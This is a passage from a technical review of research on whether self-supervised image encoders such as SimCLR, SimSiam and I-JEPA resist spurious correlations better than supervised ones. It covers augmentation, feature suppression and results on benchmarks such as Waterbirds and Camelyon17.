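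Hamidieh and colleagues' connectivity test also differed from their SimSiam training by including colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Without jitter, two views of the same digit keep more of their original colour, so the ratio during training on Colored MNIST was probably higher than 3.8.

Shen and colleagues' own experiments provide better evidence that connectivity matters. They pretrained SwAV, another self-supervised method, on 12 pairs of DomainNet domains. A formula based on the ratios $\beta/\gamma$ and $\alpha/\gamma$, in the notation used here, explained 78% of the variation in how well classifiers transferred. The exponent was 14.9 for $\beta/\gamma$ and 2.7 for $\alpha/\gamma$, so links between images of the same class in different domains mattered most. On another dataset, removing the images that looked least typical of their domain,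 which should provide most of those links, reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

### Does the graph describe real training?

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) argues against explanations of contrastive learning that rely on augmentation alone. These explanations require augmented views of different images to overlap, which may rarely happen. For example, crops from photos of two different lakes will almost never be identical pixel for pixel.

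If views of different images never overlap, each image's views are disconnected from the rest of the graph. Any feature that stays constant across the views of each image then has an eigenvalue of 1, whether it describes the bird or the background. The graph no longer favours either feature, so any preference must come from the network and how it is trained.

The paper shows this with artificial inputs made of +1s and −1s. The first few entries determine the class, and augmentation shrinks all the others by a random factor without changing their signs, so the signs in every view still identify the input it came from. Two encoders can have the same contrastive loss of 4.939, even though a linear classifier reaches 100% accuracy on one encoder's representations and 50% on the other's.

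Trained encoders fell in between. A small neural network reached 74.1% with one training set-up and 89.5% when Saunshi and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A linear encoder reached 99.5% even though its contrastive loss was higher than the neural network's in both cases, so a lower loss did not mean a better representation.

HaoChen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that a graph built only from the training images would be almost empty, but their graph covers all possible images, including near-duplicates. Simon and colleagues doubt that even this larger graph helps, because with realistic datasets and training times, the same view will almost never come from more than one image.

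The problem can be avoided by reading $\alpha$ and $\beta$ more loosely, as measures of how similarly the network represents two groups after augmentation, whether or not any views coincide. An untrained ResNet may pick up the average colour of a crop much more easily than the shape of a beak, and would then represent two birds on water as close neighbours. The eigenvalues would then depend on the network as well as the augmentation, so measurements with CLIP features may not carry over to a ResNet-18 trained from random weights.

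### What crops and colour changes remove

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the properties of an image into *content*, which augmentation never changes, and *style*, which it may change. They study encoders $g$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2\right]-H(g(x))$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are two views and the entropy $H$ is larger when the outputs are more spread out. SimCLR's loss approximates this with many negative examples. Under their assumptions, which include unlimited data and exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, the best encoder keeps all the content and none of the style. Using style would make the two views disagree, and leaving out content would reduce the entropy.

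According to this theorem, an encoder should keep both the bird and the background if augmentation changes neither. In the paper's experiments, however, encoders with too few outputs learned a mixture of the content variables, and encoders with too many kept some style as well as the content.

They then trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR's loss on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a hare and a dragon. They chose the background's hue independently of the object, so there was no spurious correlation between the two. The class scores below come from a linear classifier, and the hue scores give the share of variation that a nonlinear predictor could explain:

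| How the two views differ | Class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Object and spotlight moved before rendering | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background's hue perfectly but lost the class. Its class accuracy was 0.14, the same as random guessing among seven classes. Adding colour distortion reversed the result. An encoder can therefore drop the class even without a spurious correlation in the data.

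The last row shows that eight outputs were enough to encode both the class and the hue. An encoder of that size kept both when von Kügelgen and colleagues moved the object and the spotlight in the 3D scene instead of cropping the finished image. Cropping can cut the object out of a view, so in practice the class is not content in the theorem's sense. Their own explanation is that the encoder relied on shortcuts when they used only one type of augmentation.

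SimSiam may therefore have lost some of the information in the 2024 comparison because colour jitter was missing, rather than because it had no labels. The experiment is imperfect evidence for this because it used SimCLR's loss, and von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open whether their theory extends to SimSiam. Real backgrounds also differ in more than hue, and colour jitter can make a lake look green without giving it the texture of a forest.

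Colour can also define the class, as hair colour does in CelebA, so colour jitter could remove some of the information the probe needs. *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (2026) similarly argues that blurring and greyscale conversion destroy the colour, texture and vein patterns that often distinguish plant species. It proposes using posterisation, which reduces the number of colour levels, and affine transformations, which can shift, stretch or tilt an image, instead.

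The usual recipe does not adjust for such differences. For ImageNet, *T-REGS* (2025) follows what it describes as a common protocol: it crops each view to between 20% and 100% of the image's area, applies colour jitter with probability 0.8 and converts to greyscale with probability 0.2. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers a way to choose augmentation strength. It derives two distance terms that augmentation trades off against each other, and finds that the settings that minimise them also give the best accuracy. But it measures ordinary test accuracy on two standard benchmarks, and the best setting for a rare group could be different.

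Repeating the SimSiam experiments with colour jitter would directly test whether augmentation explains much of the loss. If it does, worst-group accuracy should rise on Colored MNIST and could fall on CelebA. Larger crops should help on Waterbirds if the encoder currently misses the bird because too few views contain it.

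## Does self-supervised training stop at the easiest features?

An encoder can fail to learn a feature even when augmentation preserves it. If an easier feature already distinguishes the training images, the self-supervised loss may be so low that learning a harder feature would barely reduce it. Researchers call this *feature suppression*. On Waterbirds, an encoder with this problem would match crops by their scenery and learn little about the bird.

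Most of the controlled experiments use SimCLR and competing features that are independent of each other. They show that suppression can occur without a spurious correlation, but they don't measure how much a correlation adds to it.

### Large digits, small digits and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, placed two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other was between 20 and 80. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images with SimCLR and another with labels, using the same random crops. They then fitted a linear classifier to recognise the small digit on its own:

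| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

With a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR ends up barely better at recognising the small digit than a network with random weights, though it still recognises the larger digit at least 97.7% of the time. The small digit is the same size in every row, so cropping alone can't explain the fall in accuracy on it. Overlap between the digits can't explain it either, since the supervised encoder learned the small digit from the same kind of images.

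The number of objects matters much less than their relative size. When all the digits were the same size, SimCLR learned as well from images with eight digits as from images with one. With sixteen digits in a grid, it beat supervised training by 98.3% to 92.4%.

In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li copied a handwritten digit onto nine places in each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different digits they used. As they used more digits, SimCLR's encoder got better at recognising digits and worse at recognising the photographed objects. Supervised accuracy on the objects hardly changed.

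Their most extreme test gave each image extra channels containing a random number that augmentation never altered. Accuracy fell quickly with only a few bits added. On CIFAR-10, the encoder ignored the picture completely before the number reached 15 bits. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was affected much less.

SimCLR's loss formula shows why a few bits can do so much damage. Suppose a batch has $N$ images and the easy feature takes $M$ equally likely values, with both views of an image sharing the same value. An encoder that outputs only this feature can't distinguish a view's partner from views of other images with the same value. On average there are $2(N-1)/M$ of these. If the temperature is low enough for all the remaining views to drop out of the sum, the average loss is at most

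$$\log\left(1+\frac{2(N-1)}{M}\right)$$

For a batch of 1,024 images, this gives:

| Easy feature | Values $M$ | Loss that remains, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.62 |
| 1 bit | 2 | 6.93 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 4.17 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1.10 |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 0.06 |

A further feature could reduce the loss by no more than the amount that remains. At 15 bits, learning to recognise the picture would reduce the loss by almost nothing. A larger batch helps, but the batch size has to double for every extra bit, and Chen, Luo and Li note that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch.

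By this calculation, a background that meant only "water" or "land" would hardly suppress other features, because one bit leaves most of the loss in place. Suppression on Waterbirds would have to come from the details that distinguish one lake from another. In Colored MNIST, the colour carries close to one bit, so a contrastive encoder can lower its loss much further by learning the digit as well. SimSiam's loss doesn't compare an image with other images, so the calculation doesn't explain its 80.7% on Colored MNIST.

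### Equally good solutions

Training for longer won't necessarily fix suppression, because an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest possible loss. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves this for SimCLR's loss when each image is compared against an unlimited number of others. The paper defines a feature as suppressed if the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes.

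The proof assumes that the features are independent and that each is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's outputs. An encoder that outputs only the first feature then minimizes the loss, because it gives both views of an image the same output and spreads the outputs for different images as evenly as possible. An encoder that outputs only the second feature also minimizes it. The assumption is strong because it requires each feature to be rich enough to fill the whole output space, which a colour with only two values cannot do.

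To see which features SimCLR learns in practice, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on 100,000 artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. They left out the augmentations that alter colour. Encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise colours better but shapes and textures worse. The researchers also trained 7 encoders on photographs of objects with handwritten digits pasted over them. Here, encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better but the objects worse.

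These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may partly reflect the choice of temperature. The encoders were trained with different settings, including temperature, but Robinson and colleagues calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5. This gave an advantage on the loss to encoders trained at or near 0.5, which were also the ones that favoured colour.

A low temperature gives more weight to other images that look similar to the current one. If two images have the same colour, the encoder must use shape or texture to separate them. Lower temperatures therefore improved the encoding of shape and texture at the expense of colour. This agrees with the digit experiment above, where SimCLR kept more information about the small digit at a temperature of 0.05 than at 0.2.

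Robinson and colleagues also proved an extreme version of this trade-off. If all the images being compared share the same value of a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. In the experiment with photographs, an encoder trained at a high temperature recognised objects less well than before training, which shows that self-supervised training can remove usable information.

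Later work suggests several causes. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) lists temperature, augmentations that destroy features, and hidden assumptions about how the data are distributed. In a study of audio encoders, *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) reports that adding captioned data did not fix the problem, which it attributes to the structure of the training collection.

### Which features fit into the encoder?

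If several solutions have the same loss, something else must determine which one training finds. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* that gradient descent is biased toward simple solutions, which in their theory are those with the smallest weights.

They analyse a linear encoder with $p$ outputs, trained with the spectral contrastive loss from the augmentation-graph analysis. Every image contains a class feature of strength $\phi_1$, a subclass feature of strength $\phi_2$ and one of $K-2$ irrelevant features, such as a type of background. Augmentation changes only the noise. The variances of the features, with an entry of 1 for a constant output, form the list

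$$\left[\,1,\ \phi_1^2,\ \phi_2^2,\ \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}\,\right]$$

Dividing by $K-2$ accounts for each irrelevant feature appearing in only one image out of $K-2$. If $p\le K$ and $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest entries, some encoders with the lowest loss still represent the class, but the one with the smallest weights does not represent it at all.

For example, with $K=4$, a class feature of strength 0.8, a subclass feature of strength 1 and two irrelevant features of strength 1.4, the list is 1, 0.64, 1, 0.98, 0.98. An encoder with five outputs can keep everything, but one with four drops the class feature, for the same reason that a penalised probe neglects features with low variance.

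The result fills a gap left by the augmentation graph, which does not rank features that survive augmentation perfectly. Among those features, the smallest-weights rule favours the one with the most variance. Xue and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent always finds the solution with the smallest weights. In their simulations, it behaved as the theorem predicts, and the encoder stopped encoding the class once an irrelevant feature had more variance.

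A wider encoder isn't always enough. Another theorem assumes that there are so many irrelevant features that almost every image has its own, and that augmentation changes the class slightly but not the irrelevant feature. The solution with the smallest weights then leaves out the class, however many outputs the encoder has. The number of irrelevant features $K$ must grow faster than the square of the number of images $n$, because about $n^2/2K$ pairs of images are expected to share a feature. A Waterbirds background might act like such a feature if its details are unique to that photograph.

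Xue and colleagues also tested encoder width on CIFAR-10 images with two random bits added. Widening a ResNet-18 from 32 outputs to the usual 512 raised ten-class accuracy from 34.4% to 72.0%, and doubling the width again raised it to 76.7%. Widening only the last block from 32 to 512 outputs raised accuracy to 58.1%, so much of the benefit seems to come from the later layers. However, much of the gain from widening could come from wider networks being better in general, and there is no matching test without the random bits to show how much comes from reduced suppression.

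The theory assumes that every combination of features is equally common. It explains how an encoder could fail to represent the bird even if birds and backgrounds were unrelated, but it does not address the effect of a 95% correlation.

### Images that fit the correlation are learned sooner

Zhu and colleagues did include a correlation, using Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which each class of object usually goes with one kind of image corruption, such as blur or frost. At the 95% level, 42,820 images had the corruption that matched their class and 2,242 had a random one. The figures here are from the 2023 version of the study, which Zhu and colleagues published in a journal in 2025.

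When the researchers trained encoders with SimCLR, the outputs for two views of the same image became similar faster for images that fitted the spurious correlation than for images that broke it. This held at every strength of correlation they tried. They found the same difference with other self-supervised methods and used it to choose which images to show more often.

No labels were involved, so the difference must come from the images. The difference fits the stepwise learning model from the previous section, in which directions that distinguish the minority groups appear late when the correlation is strong. Rarity could also contribute, since the encoder trains on fewer examples of unusual combinations of object and corruption.

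Zhu and colleagues then examined the singular values of the representation, which measure how much it varies along each of its main directions. After the first few, the values fell faster when the correlation was 99.5% than when it was 95%. The researchers interpret this as the encoder suppressing the weaker features.

That interpretation doesn't follow from the measurement alone, because the measurement used the correlated training images. Consider an encoder that records two features perfectly, each coded as +1 or −1. If the features match in 95% of images, the variances along the two main directions are 1.9 and 0.1. If they match in 99.5%, the variances are 1.99 and 0.01. The variances decay faster in the second case, even though the encoder still records both features perfectly. Measuring both encoders on the same uncorrelated images would avoid this problem.

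### Why does SimSiam score so low?

The same study compares four self-supervised methods. In the test images, the corruption is random, so it does not help to identify the object, and guessing would score 10%:

| Images that fit the correlation | SimSiam | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21.2% | 44.1% | 47.8% | 52.8% |
| 98% | 17.7% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 42.4% |
| 99% | 15.5% | 29.7% | 30.4% | 36.1% |
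| 99.5% | 13.5% | 23.0% | 22.1% | 30.3% |

These are average accuracies rather than worst-group accuracies, and they include errors from probes fitted on biased data. Even so, the choice of method changes accuracy by more than 30 points at 95%, which is as large as most differences between SimSiam and supervised training in the 2024 comparison.

SimSiam's score can't be fully explained by the fact that it doesn't push different images apart. Barlow Twins doesn't do this either, nor does DINO, which trains one network to match the outputs of another, and both beat SimCLR at 95%. SimSiam's particular way of avoiding collapse might be the full explanation.

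Pushing images apart does not protect against suppression either, as the SimCLR experiments show. Chen, Luo and Li saw suppression in preliminary random-bit tests of BYOL, another method without negatives, so it occurs both with and without them.

Weak training seems a more likely explanation for SimSiam's low accuracy. SimSiam is already close to chance at a 95% correlation, and its accuracy above chance falls by about 69% as the correlation rises to 99.5%. The fall is 68% for Barlow Twins, 62% for SimCLR and 52% for DINO. SimSiam therefore seems to perform poorly throughout rather than being unusually sensitive to the correlation. It also reached 60.4% average accuracy in the 2022 experiments on Spurious CIFAR-10, so it can learn these objects alongside a different spurious feature, at least when the probe is balanced.

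Zhu and colleagues report training SimCLR for 1,000 epochs with batches of 1,024 images, but they don't give these settings for SimSiam. Like the 2024 comparison, their study lacks a test on uncorrelated images, which could separate the effect of weak training from that of the correlation.

The 2024 comparison relied mainly on SimSiam. If SimSiam is generally harder to train on small datasets, the large supervised leads in that comparison may overstate the disadvantage of self-supervised training as a whole.

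### What do labels protect?

The digit experiments probably exaggerate how well labels protect against a spurious correlation. Supervised training seemed to avoid suppression in them, but the encoder had labels for the feature it kept, and the competing feature did not help predict those labels. Digits pasted over ImageNet photographs, for example, do not help a supervised network predict the object, whereas the background in Waterbirds helps a great deal in predicting the bird.

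Chen, Luo and Li also didn't report whether the supervised ImageNet encoder could still recognise the digits. It may have dropped them, since its labels didn't require them. Xue and colleagues give a more balanced comparison on CIFAR-100 images with a random bit. They trained one encoder with ordinary contrastive learning and another with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together all images with the same label. The labels covered 20 broad classes, such as fish or flowers. The supervised encoder was better at recognising these classes (61.1% against 52.3%) but worse at recognising the 100 finer classes within them (28.1% against 34.1%).

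The one supervised result for Corrupted CIFAR-10 is for Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images an earlier network got wrong. Zhu and colleagues quote its scores, which make sense only if they are listed from the strongest correlation to the weakest. In that order, the method scores 42.2% at a 95% correlation and 24.7% at 99.5%. Plain SimCLR would then be slightly ahead at 95%, 98% and 99%, and slightly behind at 99.5%. Differences in training could account for gaps of two or three points, but there is no sign of a large supervised advantage on this dataset.

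### Masked and predictive models

Masked autoencoders reconstruct the colours of an image's hidden patches. I-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture, instead predicts a second encoder's representations of those patches, as *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) explains. The second encoder's weights are a moving average of the weights of the encoder being trained.

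These methods have their own shortcuts. In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained I-JEPA on 100 ImageNet classes with masks of different shapes but equal total area. A linear classifier scored 64.3% with masks of four large blocks, but only 40.8% with masks of scattered patches. A scattered patch has visible neighbours, so the model can fill it in from local colour and texture without recognising the object.

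The target makes this worse because it is a moving average of the encoder. If the encoder starts to represent only local texture, the target soon does the same, and the prediction becomes even easier. In one comparison, replacing the moving target with a fixed one reduced the difference in accuracy between random and block masks from 19 points to 1.5. With pixel targets, which the encoder also can't change, accuracy varied by 7 points across all the mask shapes, compared with 25 for I-JEPA.

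*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) studied competition between features in JEPA models that predict the next image in a sequence. It describes an experiment in which a small pattern took over most of the representation when it stayed fixed throughout each sequence. When the pattern changed at random from one image to the next, the model ignored it. The fixed-pattern result resembles the random-bit experiment, since a feature that never changes within a sequence is trivial to predict.

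Whether the encoder keeps a feature depends on more than how easy that feature is to predict. In theory, among the sets of features that fit in its representation, the encoder keeps the one whose current values give the most information about that set's next values. Levy and colleagues tested this with two pairs of images and a representation of only three numbers. When they made one pair easier to predict, the encoder represented that pair better and the other pair worse, although the other pair had not changed. An unpredictable traffic light also became easier to read from the representation when its colour helped predict what the other images would do.

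Neither of these 2026 studies includes a spurious correlation between a class and a background, measures worst-group accuracy, or trains a supervised encoder for comparison. The closest evidence for masked models is the masked autoencoder's low worst-group score on Waterbirds, described earlier, and Zhu and colleagues' finding that a masked autoencoder trained on CelebA learned blond men more slowly than blond women.

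## When does the supervised encoder lose more?

Shi and colleagues got the opposite result from the 2024 comparison. They trained three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), several autoencoders and a supervised encoder on the same biased images, and compared them using probes fitted on uncorrelated data. When the spurious feature matched the class in every training image, the supervised encoder lost far more of the core feature than the others did.

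### When the spurious feature predicts every label

The earlier SimSiam result on joined digits and photographs showed this. Across all three self-supervised methods, a probe for the photograph averaged 86.1% accuracy, compared with a near-chance 51.5% for the supervised encoder. The autoencoders averaged 79.9%, so an encoder can keep information about the photograph without comparing views.

The supervised network was also the narrowest of the four that didn't reconstruct images. A search over settings gave it 16 channels in its first layer and gave SimSiam 128. But width probably isn't the explanation, because the plain autoencoder also had 16 channels and scored 81.1%.

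The second dataset, CdSprites, contains simple coloured shapes. In the biased version, each shape always has its own colour. Every encoder kept the colour perfectly, but a probe for shape scored 82.7% on average with the self-supervised encoders and 44.0% with the supervised one. Guessing would score 33.3%. SimSiam was the weakest self-supervised method, at 69.2%, and BYOL the best, at 91.1%.

Colour predicts every label here, so a supervised network can bring its loss close to zero without learning shape. SimCLR's loss stays high if the encoder learns only colour. With batches of 64 images, an encoder that gives every image the same output has a loss of $\log 127=4.84$. An encoder that outputs only a colour with three equally common values still has a loss of about $\log 43=3.76$, by the calculation used earlier for random bits. Learning shape is one way to reduce it further.

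### Below a perfect correlation

Shi and colleagues also trained encoders on CdSprites with correlation coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Probes predicted shape perfectly from both the supervised and self-supervised encoders at all three values. The 39-point difference therefore arises somewhere between 0.75 and 1.

That fits the earlier argument about minority images. For two equally common classes, a coefficient $r$ means that the spurious feature matches the class in a share $\lambda=(1+r)/2$ of the images. The relative training signal for the core feature then becomes

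$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)=1-r^2$$

At $r=0.75$ it is still 0.44. CdSprites has three classes, so the formula applies to it only roughly. If the classes in Waterbirds were equally common, its 95% match would correspond to $r=0.9$, which is in the range Shi and colleagues skipped.

The change in that range could be abrupt. In Qiu and colleagues' artificial data, the time a supervised network needed to learn the core feature barely changed as the spurious correlation strengthened, until the correlation passed a threshold and the time rose sharply. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more. The threshold for one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the threshold for another.

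### Tissue scans and satellite images

Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets of real images. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer. FMoW contains satellite images from around the world, and the task is to name the type of building or land use.

The perfectly correlated version of Camelyon17 contains only healthy tissue from two hospitals and only cancerous tissue from a third. In the perfectly correlated version of FMoW, each type of site comes from one region, for example wind farms from Asia and lighthouses from Oceania. The versions with a coefficient of 0.5 include images that break these pairings but have the same total number of images.

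| Dataset | Correlation added | Self-supervised, average of three | Supervised | Supervised lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | None (original data) | 89.8% | 86.8% | −3.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.5 | 85.7% | 81.5% | −4.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 1 | 80.9% | 73.4% | −7.5 |
| FMoW | None (original data) | 29.6% | 35.6% | +6.0 |
| FMoW | 0.5 | 30.0% | 32.3% | +2.3 |
| FMoW | 1 | 26.9% | 25.7% | −1.2 |

The Camelyon17 scores are average accuracies. The FMoW scores are worst-group accuracies, but each group is a region of the world rather than a pairing of region and class.

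On FMoW, the supervised encoder's 6-point lead disappears as the correlation grows, and the self-supervised encoder ends 1.2 points ahead. That final difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so I would treat it as a tie, but the loss of the supervised lead is still a real change. The first step, from the original data to a correlation of 0.5, also makes the dataset smaller, so only the second step isolates the effect of the correlation.

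On Camelyon17, the self-supervised average combines very different scores. When the correlation was perfect, SimCLR scored 85.8% and BYOL scored 74.8%. BYOL was barely above the supervised encoder, whose scores had a standard deviation of 6 points.

The effect is much smaller than on the synthetic images because knowing the region in FMoW only narrows 62 types of site down to between 11 and 14. The supervised network still has to distinguish a lighthouse from a car park within Oceania. Similarly, a network trained on CelebA has to distinguish blond women from other women.

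This doesn't explain Camelyon17, where the hospital does determine the label. There, the colour distortion may have hidden some of the differences between hospitals' images. Shi and colleagues used the same augmentations for all their encoders, including the supervised one, but didn't test the effect of removing the distortion. Both datasets also change in other ways between training and testing, so these scores don't measure the effect of a spurious correlation alone.

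### Features that the labels ignore

A supervised network also has no reason to learn a feature that has nothing to do with the training labels but matters later.

In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) built a dataset from CIFAR-10. Five common classes had 5,000 images each and five rare classes had 10 each. In the common classes, the left half of the image determined the label and the right half came from a random photograph. In the rare classes, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label.

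One ResNet-50 was trained with SimCLR and another with labels, and probes for the five rare classes were then fitted on 25,000 balanced images. The SimCLR encoder scored 70.1% and the supervised one 44.3%. A supervised encoder trained only on the 50 images from the rare classes scored 36.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

This is class imbalance rather than a spurious correlation, because the right half of a common image was random and did not predict its label. But it shows that having some minority images isn't enough. The 50 rare images made up 0.2% of the training set, and the supervised encoder learned little about the right halves from their labels. The 56 waterbirds on land may be too few for the same reason.

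Liu and colleagues also proved, in a simplified linear model, that self-supervised training keeps a feature the labels don't depend on, while supervised training mostly loses it. The proof assumes that this feature varies a lot within the common classes. A bird that fills a small part of a photograph may vary much less than its background, so the theorem doesn't imply the same advantage on Waterbirds.

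Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, report a similar result for ordinary photographs. They trained encoders on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. MoCo v2, a contrastive method that compares each view with a stored queue of other images, scored 45.5%, against 16.1% for the supervised encoder. On CIFAR-10 itself, the supervised encoder scored 87.8% and MoCo v2 scored 82.6%.

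### When the core feature is noisier

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, identified another condition under which supervised training damages the core feature. In their model, the label equals the core feature plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. The lowest training loss comes from giving the core feature a share

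$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of the weight and the spurious feature the rest. If the core feature has a tenth of the spurious feature's noise variance, $\alpha$ is 0.91. If it has ten times as much, $\alpha$ is 0.09.

Refitting the last layer can't always undo this. If an encoder has a single output that mixes the two features in those proportions, with $\alpha=0.09$, a new last layer has to multiply the output by 11 to restore the core feature to full strength. This also gives the spurious feature ten times its normal weight, and without the correlation that feature contains only noise.

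Ye and colleagues tested the prediction on Dominoes, starting from ImageNet weights and varying the noise in the core and spurious features. Supervised training improved the refitted accuracy when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one and lowered it when the core feature was noisier.

The original Colored MNIST has this kind of noise, because its label flips make the digit less predictive of the label than the colour is. Hamidieh and colleagues left out the flips, and restoring them might shrink or reverse the supervised encoder's 14-point lead. This is an inference from the theory, because Ye and colleagues' noise experiment doesn't compare supervised encoders with self-supervised ones trained from scratch.

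### Few images, or few images per class?

Self-supervised training may simply need more data, which was one explanation for SimSiam's poor results on MetaShift and Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments point the other way. They trained encoders on subsets of different sizes and fitted each probe on the full, balanced ImageNet training set:

| Training images | MoCo v2, balanced classes | Supervised, balanced classes | MoCo v2, imbalanced | Supervised, imbalanced |
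|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4% | 54.3% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| 58,000 | 40.9% | 46.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| 29,000 | 37.0% | 40.5% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| 14,000 | 30.8% | 26.3% | 30.5% | 24.9% |

In the imbalanced sets, the rarest class had 0.4% as many images as the most common one. Imbalance hurt the supervised encoder more than the self-supervised one at every dataset size. The supervised encoder was ahead with 29,000 images or more but behind with 14,000.

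This conflicts less with the MetaShift results than it seems to. Fourteen thousand images spread over 1,000 classes is about 14 per class, whereas MetaShift has 2,276 images in two classes. Supervised training probably does worst when each class has few labelled images, and self-supervised training when there are few images in total. No experiment described here varies these two quantities separately on spuriously correlated data.

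Liu and colleagues also trained the self-supervised encoders for more epochs on the smaller subsets to keep the number of training steps the same. Self-supervised encoders could do much worse on a small dataset if the training schedule were also short.

### Does augmentation spare the core feature?

Shi and colleagues augmented the digit and the photograph separately before joining them, so every view contained part of the photograph. A crop of a Waterbirds image, however, can miss the bird. This difference may explain some of the disagreement with the 2024 study, but nobody has repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment with crops of the joined image.

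Augmentation can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues' SimCLR encoder retained information from the right halves of their images, although the only change they describe to the usual augmentation is turning off horizontal flips. But half an image is much larger than a distant bird, so a random crop is less likely to leave it out.

The lack of colour distortion is also a weaker explanation for the 2024 results than it first seemed. Shi and colleagues trained on CdSprites without colour distortion, and their self-supervised encoders still learned shape when colour perfectly predicted the label. However, CdSprites contains simple, isolated shapes, so cropping may do less harm there than in images of a bird in a forest.

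Zhong and colleagues provide the most direct test of a conflict between augmentation and image content. They cut every CIFAR-10 image into a grid, rearranged the pieces in the same fixed order, and trained encoders on the rearranged images. In other tests, they shuffled the pixels within each piece or changed the brightness. Across these tests, the supervised encoder lost an average of 16.7% of its original accuracy, and four self-supervised encoders lost between 20.3% and 25.2%. On 100 ImageNet classes, MoCo v2 lost 28.0%. The supervised encoder lost about 11% based on the accuracies in the paper's table, although the paper's text gives 6.65%.

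Zhong and colleagues suspected that cropping an already shuffled image produced views with no consistent structure, so they cropped first and shuffled afterwards. With the coarser grid, this raised MoCo v2's accuracy from 65.4% to 77.6%, compared with 82.6% on intact images. The images were damaged in the same way in both cases, so the order of the two steps caused most of the loss.

This experiment also has no spurious correlation, because every image gets the same damage whatever its class. It supports the idea that self-supervised training depends more on suitable augmentation than supervised training does, but it doesn't show how much of the bird feature ordinary crops destroy.

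### Accuracy or loss of accuracy

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Zhong and colleagues define robustness as the share of accuracy an encoder loses when the data change. They compared encoders trained on a balanced ImageNet subset with encoders trained on an imbalanced one of the same size. These are the results for classes with fewer than 20 images in the imbalanced set:

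| Encoder | Trained on balanced data | Trained on imbalanced data | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 30.6% | 31.0% | −1.2% |
| Supervised | 44.9% | 41.0% | 8.6% |

MoCo v2 is more robust by this measure, but the supervised encoder is still 10 points more accurate on the rare classes, so it is the better choice for those classes. The within-model gap is misleading in the same way.

The measure is more informative when the encoders start from similar accuracies. Zhong and colleagues also tested encoders trained on clean ImageNet, corrupting only the images in later tasks, again by shuffling them or changing their brightness. Nine self-supervised encoders lost between 33% and 37% of their accuracy on average, and two supervised ones lost about 40%. This is a modest advantage for self-supervision, but these corruptions were absent from the training data, whereas a spurious correlation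 is present in it.

Average accuracy can also hide a weak group. On the digit-and-photograph images, the average over four equal groups was 86.1%, so the worst group could have scored as low as 44% if the other three were perfect. Such an uneven result is unlikely after a balanced fit, but Shi and colleagues didn't report the group scores.

### Reconciling the results

The choice of self-supervised method explains less of the conflict than one might expect. Hamidieh and colleagues' SimCLR encoders scored within 7 points of their SimSiam encoders on all five datasets, and on Spurious CIFAR-10 they did worse (36.5% against 43.4%). Shi and colleagues' SimSiam, for its part, beat the supervised encoder on both synthetic datasets. The training data seem to matter more:

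| Condition | Encoder that keeps more | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature predicts every label | Self-supervised, by 35 to 39 points on synthetic images | Tested |
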